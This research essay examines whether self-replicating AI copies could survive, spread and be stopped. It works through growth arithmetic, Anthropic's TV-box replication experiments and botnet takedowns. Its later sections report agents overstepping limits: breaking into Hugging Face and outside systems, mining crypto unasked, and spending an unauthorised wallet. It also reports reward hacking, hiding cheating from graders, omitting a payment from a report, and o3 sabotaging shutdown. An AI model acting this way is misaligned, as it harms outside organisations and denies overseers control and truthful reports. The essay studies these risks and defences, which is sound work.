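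The last row shows how faults that stop every copy at once limit survival. If the daily chance of such a fault is 0.1%, the chance of lasting the year can't exceed 0.999^365, or 69%, even with a million copies. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they may also share a hosting company, a payment service or a faulty update. In the Village, o3 once made up a list of 93 contacts, and every other agent came to treat it as real, which wasted more than eight hours. Those agents ran on several models, so using a mixture of models doesn't necessarily make their errors independent.

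### Surviving without people

All of this assumes that people keep supplying electricity and making chips. To replace them, AI systems would need robots that could mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build data centers and keep power stations running. The robots would also need repairs and spare parts. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

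Cotra nevertheless thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will exist within ten. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of one within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree largely about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which better models could fix quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because human hands are hard to match and a robot isn't worth having if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Lee points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier and still aren't everywhere.

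The number of robots in operation depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year, factories would make about 10 million in total over ten years, which fits Cotra's estimate that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Production in the tenth year would be 5.1 million, but if each robot had to be scrapped after a week, only about 98,000 would be working at any one time that year.

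Lee's other main objection is that much of the knowledge in industry isn't written down. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, Lee says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra and Lee also discuss a route without humanoid robots, in which extremely capable AI develops tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, while Lee thinks it might take decades.

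I find Lee's doubts about the ten-year date more persuasive for the route that relies on robots, because it requires automating every job in the mines, chip factories and power stations, including jobs that hardly anyone has a reason to automate. But neither forecast is based on a count of those jobs. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs each year.

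A rogue population could do a lot of harm before that number reaches zero. It would draw power from the same grid as everyone else, and the grid's engineers wouldn't have to know or approve. A fraud or a cyberattack takes days or months, so an agent could carry one out without being able to replace a power station. Cotra thinks AI systems could even take over the world while people still did important physical work for them, some willingly and some under threat.

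An AI population that depends on human workers can't carry out some plans and keep running. If it killed everyone, it would soon lose its electricity, and if it wrecked the economy, it could lose its supply of chips and spare parts. This restrains only agents that want to keep running and understand what they rely on, so an agent with a destructive goal might go ahead anyway. The protection also weakens as automation spreads. An AI population would need the cooperation of much of society while its machines depend on tens of millions of workers, but if that number fell to a few hundred, it might be able to bribe or threaten enough people.

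## How fast copies could spread and how hard they would be to stop

A population of AI copies grows when it gains copies faster than it loses them to human intervention, crashes and unpaid bills. The doubling time is how long the population takes to double. The reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before something removes it.

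### The arithmetic of growth

If nothing intervenes and the population doubles every three days, one copy becomes

2^(30 ÷ 3) = 2^10 = 1,024 copies

in a month, and about a million in two months. Whether the growth lasts depends on the reproduction number. If it is 2, then 100 copies leave 200 successors, and those leave 400. If it is 0.8, then 100 copies leave 80, those leave 64, and by the tenth generation only about 11 remain. Any population with a reproduction number below one eventually dies out, however large it was to begin with.

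If a population doubles every three days when no copies are removed, each copy makes an average of about 0.23 new copies per day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). The reproduction number is this rate multiplied by the average number of days a copy survives, so the population shrinks if the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days. The following table starts with 1,000 copies and assumes that a copy's daily chance of removal stays constant.

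| Average survival of a copy | Reproduction number | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No removals | No limit | 1,024,000 |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 51,000 |
| 5 days | 1.2 | 2,500 |
| 3 days | 0.7 | 46 |

Cutting the copies' average survival time from ten days to five makes the final population about 95% smaller. Defenders could miss some copies for weeks and still succeed, as long as they found most of the others quickly.

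While there are only a few copies, they can all die out by chance. With a reproduction number of 2.3, a single copy and its descendants have a 43% chance (1 ÷ 2.3) of dying out without any special effort to stop them. If somebody releases ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about one in 4,000. An accidental escape might involve only one copy, so it is more likely to die out than a deliberate release of many.

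Growth also slows as the copies run out of machines to move to. In the chain that Air and colleagues ran from Canada to India, each copy took about 54 minutes. If every copy had kept copying itself at that rate, there would have been more than 100 million after a day, but there aren't nearly that many vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. For a large outbreak, copies would need either far more data-centre hardware than attackers can usually reach or a way to run on cheaper machines.

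### Anthropic's household-device experiments

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, consider copies running on cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They argue that these copies would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off, though the population might take days to double.

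新智元's *Anthropic惊人预警*, a Chinese report on the study, divides the process into finding a target, getting permission to run programs on it, setting up inference and spreading further. Most of the experiments were about inference, because each type of device needs different software and an installation can fail in many ways.

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, for about $55 each, to test whether such weak hardware could run a useful model. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model they chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. They stored each weight with fewer bits and split the model across the boxes, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). Each box ran two of the model's layers, which are successive stages of its calculation, and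 passed the result to the next box.

Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. This shows that the hardware can run the model, but the researchers set up the boxes themselves, so it doesn't show that an agent could have set them up.

In another experiment, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, got inference working on eight of nine types of hardware. The hardware included a Jetson Nano, which is a small single-board computer, as well as a more expensive Mac and RTX 4090 gaming GPU. The agent installed Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, not a copy of its own model.

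Qwen did better when earlier attempts left it notes. If an attempt failed, the harness started a new one and gave it the error messages, the strategies already tried and the previous agent's advice. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, another Chinese report, reports a success rate of 45% in the first of six generations and between 61% and 84% in the later ones. The weights never changed, so this is some evidence for Derelict's idea that copies could improve by changing their harness. The agents in the AI Village also wrote plenty of notes but rarely reread them, so it probably helped that this harness passed the notes on automatically.

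The researchers also let Qwen query a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. This made no measurable difference, apparently because Qwen often couldn't identify what to ask.

The researchers tested the whole process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. They planted a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the process. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

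Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up quickly. 新智元 reports that models with up to 30 billion weights have historically improved by 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If that rate holds, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that can replicate might follow soon after.

The researchers call this a rough estimate. Small models have improved fast enough that one could plausibly match GLM-5.2's index score by that date, but the index averages many abilities, and these models fail at combining steps. A small model with the same score could still be less reliable over a long installation. It would also have to do the work on hardware as slow as a TV box.

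### How slow the spread would be

The study estimated that setting up inference on a new device would take 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with the 26-billion-weight Gemma, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), an article by a security company. If each copy sets up one device at a time and every attempt succeeds, the setup time is also the doubling time. Starting from one copy, with unlimited targets and no removals, a month would go like this:

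| Model | Setup time | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, fastest estimate | 28 hours | 55 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B, slowest estimate | 51 hours | 18,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B, fastest estimate | 71 hours | 1,100 |
| Gemma 4 26B, slowest estimate | 150 hours | 28 |

A roughly fivefold difference in setup time accounts for the entire gap between 28 copies and 55 million. Forecasts of an outbreak's size are therefore not very reliable while the setup time is this uncertain.

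Failed attempts slow the growth further. If an attempt takes 51 hours whether or not it works, and 45% of attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1.45 every 51 hours and doubles in

51 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.45 ≈ 95 hours,

or about four days. At the 84% success rate, it doubles in about 58 hours. Passing on notes could therefore speed up the spread considerably.

Most of the delay is probably because the model generates tokens slowly. At 0.39 tokens a second, it could generate about 100,000–210,000 tokens in 71–150 hours, a plausible amount for an agent that has to read error messages and try again. Faster chips in household devices would shorten the doubling time even if the models didn't improve.

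### What two million devices would amount to

The study used Kimwolf as an example of scale. Kimwolf is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that somebody controls remotely. At its peak it had infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. If each copy of the model ran on a group of 15 boxes, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies.

量子位 reports that these copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second between them, about as much as 40 H100 GPUs. This doesn't match the measured speed, because

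133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

Reaching 80,000 would require about 0.6 tokens a second per group, 50% faster than the boxes actually ran. The lower total is safer to use, and on the same basis it equals about 26 H100s.

Either total is small. Forty H100s fill five ordinary GPU servers, which would cost about $120 an hour to rent at $3 per GPU. Renting those servers would be a much easier way to get computing power than hijacking two million TV boxes. The boxes would be useful mainly because nobody could turn them all off at once, and because many copies could work on separate slow tasks in parallel.

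Even 52,000 may be too high for boxes in different homes. The 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, but few homes have more than one or two. If each of the 15 connections needed for a token added 50 milliseconds, the time per token would rise from about 2.6 seconds to 3.3, and the speed would fall to 0.30 tokens a second. Groups would also often be missing a box. If each box is switched off 5% of the time, the chance that all 15 are on together is 0.95^15, or 46%. Unplugging a box would stop its group until another box with the same layers took over, although 量子位 writes that it wouldn't disturb the network at all. Keeping spare boxes would help, but it would leave fewer to run copies.

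### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. According to criticism quoted in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers' own software launched the agents, and the researchers told the agents to spread and left the target machines accessible without a login. Kurtzer concluded that the test was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate its headline claim.

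The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right about self-replication. GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation Android devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama model on them. Llama could not have taken over GLM-5.2's job. Switching off that one server would have stopped the worm, so the experiment is a poor demonstration of a population that can't be shut down. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this limit: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

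A weaker objection is that the researchers told the agents to spread. The study tested whether the models could replicate, not whether they would do so without being told, and a criminal could give the same instruction.

The missing login is a more serious problem. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the researchers removed some security steps and call their results an upper bound on real-world success. However, Kimwolf reached two million devices without a language model planning each infection, so insecure household devices are common. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests. Future versions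 of the experiment may therefore not need such easy targets, at least if a large model directs them.

Saxton's small experiment gives an idea of what one cheap device can run today. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, gave it three rules and allowed it to control three devices. The model followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't one of the three devices and didn't exist. This is only an anecdote from one evening with one model, but a model at this level is far from being able to install software on an unfamiliar oven.

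### Shutting down copies in different places

A model that exists only on one company's servers is the easiest to stop. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights, so they have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. The company first has to notice the problem and be willing to interrupt a service that customers are paying for. After that, it mostly just has to stop its own machines.

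Copies on rented servers are harder to find, because a rogue customer looks much like any other and can rent from many hosting companies. METR thought competent agents could probably hide most of their clusters. But each copy still depends on a company that can shut it off, and it needs time to earn enough to pay for the next copy.

If the large model from the earlier break-even example earns $30 an hour, it has $5.10 left after 3% in fees and $24 in rent. If setting up a new copy costs $600, saving that much takes about 118 hours, or nearly five days. A copy that keeps its server for 600 hours can pay for 5.1 new copies, while one that loses it after 60 hours can pay for only 0.5. Hosting companies could therefore shrink the population without finding every copy if they closed the average account in less than about 118 hours. Copies that earned less than $24.74 an hour couldn't cover their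 fees and rent, so they would lose their servers even if nobody looked for them.

A copy on a hijacked device has no account that a provider could close. The owner of a hijacked TV box, for example, pays for its electricity and may never notice that it is running slowly. Guan and colleagues point out that AI companies' controls, such as refusing requests or limiting how many a customer can make, also don't reach a worm that runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines. Defenders would have to clean the devices one by one or stop them from communicating.

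### What botnet takedowns suggest

Police and security companies have dealt with malware spread across many computers for decades. It is easiest to stop when it relies on a central server. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, and used them to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet that April. Its operators had rebuilt the botnet by November.

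A botnet without a central server can also be vulnerable to this. The computers in GameOver Zeus passed instructions directly to one another, but in 2014 an FBI-led operation redirected them to servers that investigators controlled. Copies of a model split across several computers would have a similar weakness, because the computers running each copy have to find one another and exchange results for every token. Defenders who could join one of these groups might be able to disrupt it or list its members.

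Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, shows how long an infection can last. It spread to millions of computers even though Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it first used. A group of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses it would have checked for instructions. It did relatively little harm after that, but it stayed on many computers for years.

Blocking an attacker's instructions works less well against an agent that carries its own model, because the agent can decide what to do next without them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a sufficiently distributed worm might keep operating after defenders had removed the original attacker. The paper also lists ordinary measures that still block the routes an AI worm uses, including fixing software flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines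 or parts of a network. An agent could look for another route, but each closed route gives it more work and more chances to fail.

Botnets often come back because the copies that survive a cleanup keep multiplying. Suppose defenders remove 99% of 133,000 copies and change nothing else. If the remaining 1,330 double every three days, they will make up the loss in 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days. Restarting a device cleared Mirai, a 2016 botnet that got into devices through factory-set passwords, but the device could catch it again within minutes if the owner kept the password. A permanent fix that halves the reproduction number can do more good than a large one-time cleanup.

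### Worldwide emergency options

The three emergency measures that Vermeer examined for RAND make more sense as last resorts than as responses to slow copies on TV boxes.

An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. It would also damage the hospitals, phones and computers people would need during the emergency, and some copies would probably survive. It is hard to imagine that a worm of the kind tested so far would justify using one.

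An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading between homes and break up any group whose devices were in different places. But the files would stay on the devices, and the copies could start again when the connection returned. A shutdown would only be useful if defenders could fix or disconnect enough devices before then, without the internet they normally use to distribute fixes.

Specialised AI tools could search for rogue copies and remove them, or enter vulnerable devices first and secure them. In 2003, a worm called Welchia did something similar. It spread to computers, removed another worm called Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's fix, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. An AI tool might be more careful, but it would still break into other people's computers and could make mistakes on millions of them. This approach seems much more promising on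 networks whose owners have agreed to it.

### Lowering the reproduction number

Governments can prepare by making devices harder to enter. This works somewhat like vaccination. If a copy would otherwise make 2.3 successors, making 57% of the devices immune brings the reproduction number down to one, because

2.3 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 1.

If copies spread with a reproduction number of 5, 80% of devices have to be immune to stop them. This is a minimum because real devices are rarely immune, and an agent that can't use one weakness may find another.

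The UK has banned weak default passwords on new connected devices since April 2024, and 量子位 cites this as an example of a rule that could hold back an AI worm. But the worst devices are off-brand, often come from sellers abroad and may never receive a security update. The ban also doesn't cover devices already in use. Retailers and online marketplaces could refuse to sell devices without a promised period of updates, which might be easier to enforce than a rule aimed at hundreds of obscure manufacturers.

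Internet providers could also watch for the traffic a model creates when it copies itself. At four bits per weight, a model with 26 billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes, and sending it over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second takes nearly an hour and a half. A TV box downloads that much when somebody watches a few films, but it seldom has a reason to upload that much. Red Code also suggests watching for unexpected connections between devices and for long-running inference on consumer hardware, setting up decoy devices to catch the worm, and quarantining infected devices.

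If a copy needs 71 hours to set up its first successor, a provider that disconnects infected devices within two days would stop most copies before they could make another.

Monitoring has gaps. Zhou and Freeman mention that a copy could download its weights again from a public site, which would look like an ordinary download. The site could watch for TV boxes requesting large models, but a copy might get the file elsewhere. The 50-kilobyte agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* would be too small to notice by size, so the companies that supply their models are better placed to act. Closer monitoring would also give internet providers more information about what people do at home, and many customers would reasonably object.

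Cloud companies could check who is renting powerful servers, look for patterns in how accounts open and close, and tell one another which servers they have shut down. These checks would not directly affect copies on hijacked TV boxes. They could still stop a worm like the one in Anthropic's test, because the model directing it needs a powerful server, which the worm would have to rent or steal.

That dependence may not last. Air and colleagues note that a capable system might use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or more efficient inference. If a model small enough for household devices could direct the copying, cloud companies could no longer stop the worm by closing an account, and defenders would have to secure the devices and the networks that connect them.

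## Whether models try to act independently

In most experiments so far, researchers told an agent to copy itself, break into a machine or make money. If models do these things only when told to, the danger comes mainly from people who misuse them, but if models also do them unasked, even a careful company could lose control of an agent it meant to use for ordinary work.

The evidence comes from a few experiments and, since late 2025, from real incidents at AI companies. It is easy to misread because an agent might copy itself or take money for several reasons.

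### Four kinds of behaviour

| Behaviour | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating on instruction | A researcher tells an agent to copy itself | The agent makes copies when someone asks for them and not otherwise |
| Replicating as a side effect of a task | An agent with too many customers starts more copies of itself | The agent makes copies unasked, but only while they help with the task |
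| Taking extra resources to finish a task | An agent pays a fee with somebody else's money | The agent takes roughly what the task needs and then stops |
| Pursuing survival for its own sake | An agent moves to a secret server and keeps paying the rent | The agent protects itself when this helps with no task, or abandons a task to do so |

Survival for its own sake is the hardest of these to show, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running. It can't finish a task after somebody switches it off. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" to describe how very different goals can lead to the same intermediate aims, such as getting money and staying in operation.

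In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. But the model was partway through a set of maths problems, and the shutdown would have stopped it from finishing them. Resisting shutdown after finishing the problems would be much stronger evidence of a drive to survive.

### Copying without an instruction to copy

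*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would replicate during tasks that didn't mention copying. The researchers, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used 18 models. They ran three of these with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which made 21 variants. Each variant attempted two tasks ten times each. In both tasks, the agent was a service running on Kubernetes, software that companies use to start, stop and manage many copies of a program.

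In the first task, the agent had to handle incoming requests and keep its queue and response time at healthy levels, which took at least three copies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both succeeded in all ten runs, but Claude made 20 new copies in total and Qwen made 66. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured overuse, the share of runs in which an agent made more copies than the task required. Overuse was 0% for Claude and 100% for Qwen.

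They repeated this task with four of the models and added a rule against using or interfering with the cluster's resources. In a further version they kept the rule and warned the agent that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement. These are the numbers of runs, out of ten, in which each model made at least one copy:

| Model | Original task | With the rule | With the rule and the threat |
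|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total out of 40 | 39 | 21 | 22 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can make it disregard the rule, but their figures hardly support this. With the threat, the total rose by one run and o4-mini overused resources in two runs instead of none, but such small changes could easily be due to chance. The rule itself had a large effect on two of the models and almost none on the other two. The paper's text says the Claude models stopped all replication under the rule, but Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every run.

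The second task put more pressure on the agent. An automated process kept shutting down copies of its service, and the instructions gave it the "primary mission" of keeping the service continuously available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all 21 variants in what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen made a new copy in at least one run, and 11 (52%) made too many. This fits the paper's headline claim that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

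The task was less alarming than that claim suggests. The agents had the tools to add copies, and a human engineer would normally do the same when a service is overloaded or keeps losing capacity. To complete the second task, an agent had to set up a separate deployment that the automated process wouldn't shut down. Liu and colleagues call this an "escape", but they also score it as the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most often, in seven of ten runs, which may look like determination to survive but also means that it followed its instructions best.

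The researchers could help separate the two explanations with a simple control, giving an agent the same job for somebody else's service. If the agent made just as many copies, its own survival probably had little to do with the copying.

Many of the failures look like confusion. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable replacement, saw that the original service was still shrinking, and set up another replacement that it didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total of excess copies, 90 over ten runs, but completed the task only twice. The overuse figures are also hard to interpret. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored zero on the second task, although Liu and colleagues describe a run in which it repeatedly asked for nine copies.

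Reasoning may reduce overuse. On the first task, it lowered the number of runs with too many copies from ten to eight for Qwen3-32B and from seven to five for Qwen3-8B. On the second, the two publications contradict each other about Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues list overuse in seven runs with reasoning and four without, while Liu and colleagues list the reverse. The later version is probably right, because of how the risk score works:

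risk score = share of runs with a copy × (½ × overuse rate + ½ × copy count, scaled from 0 to 1)

With an overuse rate of 40%, the score can't exceed 1 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.70, but Zhang and colleagues give that variant 0.85. They seem to have switched the two rows.

Shanghai AI Lab's earlier report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also used the overloaded-service task. For self-replication, it put most models in a green zone, where routine deployment is acceptable, and some reasoning models in a yellow zone, where stronger safeguards are needed. It put none in the red zone, where development or deployment should stop. The three publications come from the same laboratory and seem to describe the same two experiments, so they don't independently confirm one another.

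Calling this "replication" also overstates how independent the copies were. The commercial models ran on their developers' servers, so a new copy of Claude or GPT was only another copy of the harness. The experiments are good evidence that many models will copy themselves when this seems useful for a job, and that some will do so against a rule, but poor evidence that any of them wanted to survive.

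### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), by a team linked to Alibaba, describes an agent model called ROME. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and the ones that earn a reward are strengthened. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, according to passages quoted in Rude Vulture's *AI Agent Freed Itself And Started Mining Crypto Using His Owner’s Computer*.

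The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the violations continued, and they coincided with the agent using tools and running code. Nobody had told it to mine. Security systems stopped the activity, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's summary of a Reuters investigation.

This incident is the hardest to explain as an agent trying too hard to finish its work, because mining has no obvious connection to an assigned task. An agent might also mine if it wanted to cover its own running costs. However, these accounts describe no attempt to rent a server, make a copy or spend the money. A model in training tries many actions, and some of them will be strange. The incident shows that an agent can start acquiring resources without being asked, but not why this one did.

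### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Several models got out of the test environment and attacked the company, as Forlini (2026) reported. They were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives strong evidence that difficult tasks drove this behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. The agents shared information on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

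(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more time to reason.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely in future. Cheating to earn a reward is called reward hacking. During the test, agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

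In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander lists several mitigating factors for this behavior: a cybersecurity test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and some experts thought it might have built the test environment badly. None of these factors amounts to permission to attack another company.

OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and locked down the weights. On July 25 it halted all training and inference for the main research model involved and for models derived from it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve any goal of survival. The extra accounts could have helped agents keep their access for longer, which might look like evidence of such a goal, but this access also helped them search for answers.

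The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported reviewing 141,006 runs and finding six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them.

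One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an account for its task. It tried several ways of paying, and when they all failed, it found a free alternative. It seems to have sought the money to finish the task, because a model seeking money for its own upkeep would have had a reason to keep looking. The model still caused harm, since 15 outside systems ran malicious software that it had published.

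Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, because Claude had seemed to believe that everything was a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the incidents on "recklessness" (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm) and on biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

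The company found a fourth incident in August, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It did not find a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and it had already reported that the models in the first three did not copy themselves out. The Opus 4.6 version broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Trying to abort would be unusual for an agent that was trying to keep itself running.

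Anthropic notified the affected organisations, tightened its test environments and gave METR access for an independent investigation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test. This time, the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

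### Later cases

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a clearer example of an agent taking money. In June 2026, the agent had to get a cryptocurrency trading app working on a test version of the Ethereum network, but it had no tokens to pay the fees. After failing to get free ones, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI didn't discover this until an audit in September.

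The tokens had little real-world value, and the agent reasoned that this made spending them acceptable. It finished the task but left the payment out of its final report. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to get funds for itself, since it used them for the fees. The omission is still a problem, because people can't stop behaviour they don't know about. OpenAI has since added protections to keep models offline in similar tests.

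Agents can be just as persistent when very little is at stake. Amir (2026) reports in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* that agents Tencent was testing made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days, or about one every six minutes, to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. They were trying to find out which zoo gate people use, which seems unlikely to help an agent survive.

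OpenAI agents were active on a small German wiki for three months before anyone detected them, according to Paubox, an email security company, which compares this with the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A wiki only stores text, so the agents still needed computers to run their model. Three months of activity there isn't evidence that they could have carried on without OpenAI, or that they were trying to.

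METR reviewed four AI companies in early 2026 and concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them robust.

### Over-persistence or self-preservation?

OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their incidents mainly to over-persistence, meaning that the models kept working at a task after they should have given up. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted by Scientific American, takes a similar view of the Hugging Face attack and answered no when asked whether it was really a case of an AI running amok.

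Both companies have a reason to prefer this explanation, because an overeager model sounds easier to fix than one with aims of its own. Anthropic's change of mind is also a reason not to trust what a model writes about its motives. If Claude's statements that it was in a simulation were unreliable, the absence of any stated wish to survive is not conclusive either. But the case for over-persistence also rests on what the agents did, including the concentration on unsolved tasks at OpenAI and the 2,600 attempts to answer a question about a zoo.

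Zhang and colleagues are more inclined to interpret the behavior as self-preservation, describing a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake". Liu and colleagues also describe an agent's move to a new deployment as a self-preservation strategy. This interpretation is questionable because the shutdown threat barely changed the results, and the other task told agents to keep their service running.

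Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, holds a position between the two. Writing about other problems that OpenAI disclosed, he argues that models use early forms of instrumental convergence to complete their assigned tasks, even when this means getting around their restrictions. On this view, an agent might seek money or avoid shutdown only because doing so helps it complete its task.

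The two main explanations predict different behavior once the task is finished. An over-persistent agent should stop pursuing money, access and its own survival, while an agent with a drive for self-preservation should keep pursuing them. Most of the incidents fit over-persistence better. The ROME case could fit either explanation, and too few details are public to tell which is right.

Over-persistence is only partly reassuring, because some tasks never end. An agent told to make as much money as possible never finishes, so it always has a reason to stay online and replace a lost server. A persistent enough agent might behave much like one that wanted to survive.

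### Agents that people launch on purpose

An agent can be dangerous without a drive for self-preservation, because a person can tell it to survive, as the builders of the Automaton did. In the Shanghai researchers' tests, 18 of 21 variants copied themselves when given only a short instruction about keeping a service available.

OpenAI expects attackers to refine groups of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face and use them deliberately. It advises companies to treat this as a credible near-term threat. The accidental incidents matter even if no model is trying to survive, because they reveal abilities that attackers could use.

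Motives affect which safeguards will work. OpenAI found that the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. Measures like these can prevent many accidents. But someone who deliberately launches an open-weight model can leave them out, so the useful defences against that person are outside the model.

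## How evaluations measure autonomy

Evaluators can test the separate skills that independent operation requires, let an agent try the whole process in a closed environment, or measure how difficult a task the model can finish in general and infer how well it would operate on its own. All three approaches test a model's capability to operate independently, not its propensity to do so.

### Tests of separate skills

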